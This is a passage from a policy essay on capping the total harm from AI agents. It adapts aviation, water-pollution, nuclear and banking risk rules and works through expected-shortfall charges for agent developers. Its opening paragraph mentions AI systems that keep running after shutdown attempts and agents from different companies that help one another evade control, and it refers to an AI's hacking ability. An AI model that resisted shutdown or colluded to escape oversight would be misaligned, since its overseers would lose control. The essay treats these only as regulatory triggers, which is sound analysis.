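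A regulator should therefore treat the trillion-dollar limit as a late check and combine it with triggers that have no minimum cost, such as an AI system that keeps running after its owner tries to shut it down, agents from several companies that help one another evade control, or an essential service that can no longer operate without AI. OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 show that such triggers can work. Constantin attributes the rewrite of OpenAI's framework to Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face, neither of which depended on a damage estimate.

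### How other fields divide a total

Regulators in several other fields start with a total they can accept and derive limits for individual systems from it. In aviation, a failure that would normally destroy a large aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. US and European guidance on aircraft certification derives the figure in four steps:

1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
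2. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of them, or one per ten million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic.
4. Dividing one in ten million equally among 100 failures gives one in a billion for each.

The guidance calls the number 100 arbitrary. The limit applies per flight hour, so it permits twice as many accidents if people fly twice as much. Besides limiting the probability, the rules for large aircraft forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

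An AI regulator could copy the arithmetic. If it accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss and assumed 100 possible shared causes, it could allow each cause a yearly chance of one in a million. But engineers have decades of data on aircraft parts and still make mistakes. Boeing rated failures of a flight-control system on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI agents could all fail together, so the number 100 would be even more arbitrary than it is in aviation.

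Water pollution offers a clearer way to share out a sum. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a river, lake or bay can receive and still meet water-quality standards. They then divide it up:

total load = permitted sources + other sources + margin of safety

In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay to 185.9 million pounds a year and divided that total among six states and the District of Columbia. Factories and sewage works need permits, which regulators can tighten. Runoff from farm fields mostly needs no federal permit, so that part of the total is much harder to enforce. A limit on total AI harm would be similarly hard to enforce for models that anyone can download and run. AI harm also differs from nitrogen because a shared cause can make 200,000 agents do all their harm on the same day.

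Nuclear regulators have had to deal with shared causes more directly. A common US benchmark is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. With about 95 reactors, this allows roughly one such accident a century across the country. For a site with four reactors, adding the four probabilities gives an average of one damaged core every 2,500 years.

That average doesn't show how many cores would be damaged together. Suppose half of each reactor's risk comes from an earthquake that would damage all four. The site then has about a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of losing every core at once, even though each reactor meets the benchmark. In 2011 one tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima. A limit per site, or on the size of a joint release, would account for this risk, unlike a limit per reactor.

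Bank regulators require extra capital from banks whose failure could do the most harm to others. Under the international Basel rules, banks normally need high-quality capital, which can absorb losses, equal to at least 7% of their risk-weighted assets. The most important global banks need an additional 1% to 3.5%, depending on their size, complexity, links to other banks, activity across borders and how hard they would be to replace. This surcharge makes each of these banks responsible for part of the risk it creates for the whole system, but it doesn't directly measure whether many smaller banks hold the same risky assets. An AI surcharge based only on a developer's size would likewise fail to measure whether many smaller developers' systems share the same risks.

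### Charging purchasing agents for shared causes

The economist Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed measuring each bank's contribution to system-wide risk by its losses when the whole system does worst. Under the same approach, each AI developer's charge would be the average loss from its agents in the 1% of years with the highest total losses. The charges add up to the average total loss in those years, which is the expected shortfall described earlier.

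Suppose two developers each supply half of the purchasing agents, and every agent has a 1% chance of failing each year. Developer A updates all its agents at once. Developer B tests each update on a few agents first, so a single flaw is less likely to reach all of its agents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly chance of a flaw that makes them all fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
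| Expected loss from that flaw | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Expected loss from separate failures | $4.5 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Total expected loss | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $54.5 billion | About $10 billion |

A limit on each agent's failure rate would treat the developers alike, but A's charge is more than five times B's. Separate failures cost about the same every year, so they add roughly their expected loss to the charge. A's shared flaw has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, so it occurs in one tenth of the worst 1% of years. It costs $500 billion when it does, which adds $50 billion to the charge, a hundred times the flaw's expected loss.

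Now suppose the regulator sets a limit of $50 billion on the average loss in the worst 1% of years. It allocates $20 billion to each developer and keeps $10 billion as a margin of safety for causes that neither controls, such as a flaw in a connection standard that both use. B is within its allocation. A has several ways to comply:

- It can reduce the chance of a shared flaw to about 1 in 3,200.
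- It can reduce its number of agents to about 36,700.
- It can buy B's unused $10 billion, if the regulator allows trading, and reduce the chance of a shared flaw to about 1 in 2,000.

A weakness of the charge is that it does not depend on the chance of losing everything at once. If A divided its agents equally between two base models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing completely, the chance of losing all $500 billion would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but the charge would stay the same. The regulator would therefore need a second rule, similar to the ban on catastrophic single failures in aircraft. It could require, for example, that no single flaw can cause more than $250 billion in losses, which would limit each base model to 50,000 agents unless the developer had reliable barriers between them.

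The larger problem is estimating the chance of a shared flaw. Developer A has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the chance is low, and A has a financial reason to choose a low estimate. The regulator could instead start from the pessimistic assumption that an agent's entire 1% failure rate comes from a flaw shared by every agent. A $20 billion allocation would then cover only 4,000 agents. A developer could get permission for more by demonstrating staged updates, spending limits and a tested way to switch agents off.

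This approach would slow down useful products, and the regulator might never get enough evidence to set the charges accurately. Even rough charges would have some value because they would reward developers for reducing shared causes of failure, which a limit on the failure rate does not do. The regulator could leave separate failures mostly to the companies that own the agents, and to their insurers, since in this example those companies bear the losses themselves.

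### Who could enforce an allocation

Whoever enforced the allocation would need to know how many agents each developer supplies, inspect the causes of their failures, and have the power to stop further deployment. The EU's AI Office is the closest existing candidate because it is part of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and request that they restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act doesn't set a total limit for the Commission to divide among providers, so an allocation would probably need new legislation.

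US state laws such as SB 53 do not cap the summed risk either. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stronger rules, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, evaluators with access to companies' internal operations, and regulators with the power to block both commercial releases and internal training. His proposal would still assess models one at a time, but a regulator with these powers could also enforce an allocation.

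A national regulator could control only part of a worldwide total. If one country tightened its limits, developers elsewhere could supply the same agents. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers and that countries harmonise their standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has also called for international standards, covering both open and closed models, to help solve collective action problems. Shared standards would make countries' risk estimates comparable, but governments would still have to agree on the total and on each country's share.

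Models that people can download are the hardest case. After releasing one, the developer may not know how many agents use it and cannot switch them off. A regulator could charge the developer before release, based on a cautious forecast of how many people will use the model. It could also place limits on the payment companies and cloud services that the agents depend on, since those businesses can see the transactions and stop them.
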